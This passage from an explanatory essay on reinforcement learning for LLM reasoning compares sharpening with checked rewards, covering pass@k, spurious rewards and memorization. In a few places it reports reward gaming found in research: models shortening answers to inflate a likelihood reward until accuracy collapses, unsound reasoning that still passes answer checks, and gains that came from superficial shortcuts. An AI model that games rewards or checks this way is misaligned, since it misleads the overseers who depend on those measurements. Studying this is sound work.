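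Reinforcement learning can approach the same target gradually. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and a penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies each correct answer's probability by e^(1/β) and then rescales, as vote training does for the majority answer. The correct answer becomes more likely than the favourite once β is below about 0.51, and the result approaches the conditioned distribution as β approaches zero.

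| Target | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sharpening with a power of 2 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Checked reward, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Checked reward, β = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Correct answers only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If all the samples come from one fixed model, the accepted answers keep their relative probabilities, as they do with a majority label. Conditioning on acceptance therefore doesn't sharpen the choice among correct answers.

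### When few answers pass, or none

The result of an outside check is new information, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits the retrained model to what the starting model contained. But each result carries little. If 10% of samples pass, the average is at most

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

When 10% of answers pass, a pass provides 3.3 bits of information and a failure only 0.15. The actual amount can be lower, because checking the same wrong answer a second time adds nothing. At a pass rate of 1%, the average is at most 0.08 bits per check.

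Filtering keeps only the samples that pass the check, so a question with no correct sample adds nothing to the training data. If each sample has a 10% chance of being correct, 43% of batches of eight will have no correct sample. If the chance is 0.1%, 97% of batches of 32 will have none.

STaR, an early method of training on checked reasoning that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, included a way around this problem. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question. The researchers kept the attempts that reached the reference answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the resulting model to write the next round of attempts. When an attempt failed, they showed the model the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. They then removed the hint and trained on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. A hint gives the model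 much more information than a failed check, because it contains the answer. But when the model already knows the answer, it can reach it through unsound reasoning and still pass the check.

### The same training with and without a check

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two kinds of signal by using the same reinforcement learning procedure and changing only the reward. One reward was the starting model's log-probability for the whole answer, and the other was whether the final answer was correct.

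They trained two models of about three billion parameters on competition problems for 500 steps, and a stronger four-billion-parameter model on harder problems for 1,000 steps. The table shows pass@1, and its "best" column uses a version saved before the decline. HMMT is a university-run competition for school students.

| Model and test | Before (%) | Own likelihood, best (%) | Own likelihood, final (%) | Correctness, final (%) |
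|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 58.3 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

Rewarding correctness gave higher accuracy and stayed stable. With likelihood as the reward, accuracy rose and then collapsed, even though the reward kept rising. The collapse therefore came from the choice of reward rather than a failure to optimise it. Responses also became shorter, as expected, because whole-answer probabilities favour shorter answers.

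To test this explanation, Mittal and colleagues repeated the training with a fixed response length. The model kept writing to the limit even after a marker that would normally end its answer, so it could no longer raise its reward by stopping early. This prevented the collapse. On MATH500, the final Qwen2.5 model scored 60.0% instead of 19.6%, and the final Llama model scored 44.5% instead of 1.9%. Rewarding correctness at the same fixed length still did better, at 65.8% for Qwen2.5 and 50.6% for Llama.

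The fixed-length runs also show the downside of sharpening more clearly. Qwen2.5's pass@16 on MATH500 fell from 87.5% before training to 79.6% with likelihood as the reward, and Llama's fell from 76.3% to 72.4%. With correctness as the reward, both rose slightly, to 89.4% and 79.2%.

In the ordinary runs, pass@16 separates the two rewards less well. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Before (%) | Own likelihood, best (%) | Correctness, best (%) | Correctness, final (%) |
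|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 45.6 | 60.0 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 48.9 | 52.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.1 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 32.2 |

The best saved model trained with the likelihood reward beat the best one trained with the correctness reward on two of the three tests. The differences are small for tests of only 30 problems each, but both rewards clearly improved on the starting model. Sharpening can therefore raise pass@16 a good deal if it stops in time, and the main advantage of the correctness check in these runs was that nobody had to know when to stop training.

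Searching for probable answers without training gave mixed results. On MATH500, beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers at once, raised Qwen2.5's score to 69.2%, above the 66.9% from training that rewarded correctness. On AIME 2024, power sampling lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 29.5% to 27.6%. Part of that loss may come from the sampler, because with an exponent of 1 it should match plain sampling but scored only 22.4%.

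The researchers also combined the two signals by training towards p^α × e^(r/β), where r is the reward for correctness. With α = 4 and no reward, Qwen3-4B ended at 23.0% on AIME 2024. Adding a strong reward (β = 0.0001) raised this to 40.1%. With α = 1, so that only the reward changed the target, the same reward gave 45.3%. Mild sharpening (α = 1.25) sometimes helped slightly on the hardest problems.

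With β = 0.0001, the ideal result on the training questions is almost exactly the distribution conditioned on correctness, so accuracy on them would be close to 100%. Answers to the test questions were not checked during training, so accuracy on those depends on what carries over from the training questions through the shared parameters.

### The pass@k evidence for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that rewarding answers that pass a correctness check also sharpens a model's existing preferences. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but as the number of samples grew, the starting models caught up and usually overtook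 them.

The gap widened with training. The next table follows Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 others held out.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
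| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

These runs used GRPO. Models trained with five other algorithms had a pass@256 of 67.0% to 69.7% on the new problems. Some did about as well as the original model, but none did clearly better.

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Luck is a less likely explanation for the coding result, where a trained model solved 20 problems in a published range of about 50, and its starting model had solved 19 of those 20.

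Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed lower than the original's. Training on solutions written by a stronger model instead raised pass@k above the original model's at every k. Those solutions contained much more outside information than a pass or a fail does.

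### What pass@k can and can't prove

If the starting model solves a problem with sound reasoning within 256 samples, the trained model's success on that problem isn't new knowledge in the sense used here. Pass@k can establish this well for individual problems, but it gives weaker support for other conclusions.

Pass@k can fall even when a model can still solve every problem it could solve before. Suppose a model solves each of two problems with probability 0.02, giving a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99%. Training raises one probability to 1 and lowers the other to 0.001. Pass@1 is now 50% and pass@256 is 61%. The model can still solve the second problem, since 5,000 samples would include a correct solution with 99% probability. But a user limited to 256 samples now has only a 23% chance of getting one, down from 99%.

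If the starting model fails, that doesn't prove it lacked the ability either. If 256 samples contain no correct answer, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. Training might have raised it from 1% to 50%. More samples lower this upper bound but never bring it to zero.

Guessing causes the opposite error. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The starting model had reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, it had done so on five of six.

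Even a correct solution may not show general ability. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on a scheduling problem and a sequence problem, where each question had exactly one best solution. Scores rose, but often because training had reinforced superficial shortcuts. A pass@k score counts any right answer as a success, even one reached by a shortcut.

Success on tasks that are hard to guess, and that the starting model fails with the same large budget, would be stronger evidence of new ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses roughly this standard.

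### Why rare correct answers get left behind

A trained model can do worse than its starting model when both get many attempts at each problem, and this might come from the way it learns from correct answers. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) tested this explanation on formal proofs in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. The proof checker Lean verified every step, so a lucky final answer couldn't pass. They trained a theorem-proving model on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO improved results for up to about 16 attempts per theorem, but with several hundred attempts the trained model did worse than the starting model.

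If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

The effect of raising p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, by a fifth depends on its starting value. If p is 1/2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, while pass@512 was already almost 100%. If p is 1/512, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. To improve results with many attempts, training must therefore make rare correct proofs more likely.

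GRPO mostly failed to do this. The researchers ranked each theorem's correct proofs by their probability before training, and found that training usually made the most likely proofs more probable but almost never did so for the rarest. They call this rank bias and suspect that the optimiser causes it, because the training objective doesn't favour likely proofs. Another possible reason is that the update rule for separate logits raises each correct answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability.

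Their remedy reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter if it was among the most likely in its group. Wrong proofs still get no reward. Combining this with a stronger penalty and two passes over each batch raised success rates when the model had many attempts, but lowered them slightly when it had one or two. During a single run through the 9,600 theorems, the starting model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860 and the revised method 8,065.

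Extra passes helped even without the changed reward. The most likely proofs soon reached the clipping limit, so later passes acted on the rarer ones. Repetition therefore increased variety here, although it reduced variety in the Skywork team's runs. *CoRPO* (2025) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which penalising only wrong answers improved pass@k across the whole range of k, while reinforcing only correct ones reduced variety.

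In a larger experiment, the revised method raised pass@128 on 200 held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. The model's original developers had already raised it to 87.5% using reinforcement learning with different training data. Checked rewards can therefore improve results even when the model gets many attempts, and the loss at large k isn't inevitable.

### Gains from random rewards

If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may hardly need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

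Other poor signals worked too. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues reported gains of 13.8 points from rewarding only the answer's format, 24.1 from rewarding incorrect answers and 27.1 from a majority vote. But the gains depended heavily on the model, and the same rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2, two other families of open models.

The researchers think even random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, because clipping holds back rare tokens but not very likely ones. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often writes out a program as part of its reasoning, without running it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers that do this from 65% to over 90%. On this account, random rewards helped Qwen because this habit happened to work well, and other models had no such habit to amplify.

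In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed instead that random rewards might simply make Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall memorized answers more often. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When they repeated the test on problems published after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced any. The Qwen model had evidently seen many of the MATH500 problems in pretraining.

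To remove memory as a factor, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed performance. This supports the memory explanation, though the arithmetic problems also leave less room than MATH500 for a useful habit such as writing a program, and their reward, unlike the one for MATH500, gave partial credit for close answers.

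Putting questions in Qwen's official chat format also greatly lowered the base model's starting score, so much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to what it scored without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers, whose starting scores were lower than those in official releases and standardised tests.

The two main explanations can both be partly right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* uses training data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and reports that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes entropy. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that switch the network from reasoning to recall. But that paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

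Both explanations weaken the evidence from Qwen2.5 models on MATH500, including many of the gains from majority votes and power sampling, because some of those gains may also reflect memorization or format. Neither explanation makes correctness irrelevant in general.

### Evidence that checked rewards do more

The same arithmetic experiment provides evidence against the view that training only sharpens existing preferences. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score was higher than its best score in 16 attempts before training. Wu and colleagues take this as progress beyond the starting model's limit. But 16 attempts is a small number for estimating that limit, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its own best score in 16 attempts.

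Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether sharpening could reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. Training with checked answers raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling did no better than choosing the most likely token at each step. They then generated text with the starting model, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the starting model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

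At each of those positions, the trained model's top-ranked token was one that the starting model had ranked second or lower. When the researchers inserted the starting model's top-ranked token after the same opening word, accuracy reached only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices. Sharpening token by token would therefore have favoured the tokens that led to lower accuracy. Sharpening whole answers could in principle favour a less likely token, and the power sampler's poor result doesn't fully rule this out, because the sampler may have failed to find the answers that such sharpening would favour.

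Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain from training. The two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The starting model's variety, which training had reduced, was still useful once a few decisions changed.

The clearest test of when training goes beyond sharpening comes from models whose entire training the researchers controlled. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch on nine million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers set how often the training games showed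 a player switching from the key to the hammer.

When the hammer appeared in one of every 23 such decisions in the games, reinforcement learning usually taught the model to switch to it. When it appeared in one of 232 or fewer, the model didn't learn to switch in any of 90 runs. Training instead reduced the small probability the model gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half, which is the sharpening that critics describe.

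But more training changed the outcome. At one in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when given four or eight times as many attempts. The result depended on how many groups of attempts included at least one that switched and won. If a single attempt does so with probability q, a group of N contains such a success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same formula as for pass@k. Adding up this probability over all groups gives the expected number of successful groups, and this number, calculated before training, predicted the result. With about 10 expected successful groups, a run had a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch. The chance rose to one in two with 35 and nine in ten with 80.

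This count explains why training repeatedly on the same problems can help. With 400 problems shown once each, only one of ten runs learned the switch, but all ten did when each problem appeared eight times. The count also explains why larger groups did worse on a fixed number of attempts, since a second success in the same group adds little. Starting again from the original model discarded the progress a run had already made.

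In successful runs, the model nearly always learned to switch tools for all nine tested pairs of obstacle and tool. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. The check had strengthened a general rule, which also applied where the model had no direct experience.

Such a run has gone beyond sharpening, because a rare choice has overtaken a common one. The model hasn't gained new knowledge in the strict sense, since it already made that choice occasionally before the run. The problem from the start of this section remains for actions that never succeed in training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* makes the same point about the hardest problems, where new methods are most needed but the model gets no reward, and argues that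 a curriculum can take a model past this limit.

The figure of 35 successful groups applies only to this puzzle world and training method, and lower learning rates raised the number two- to threefold. The largest network in the experiment had 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried one with seven billion, but it couldn't yet play whole games reliably enough for them to repeat the experiment.
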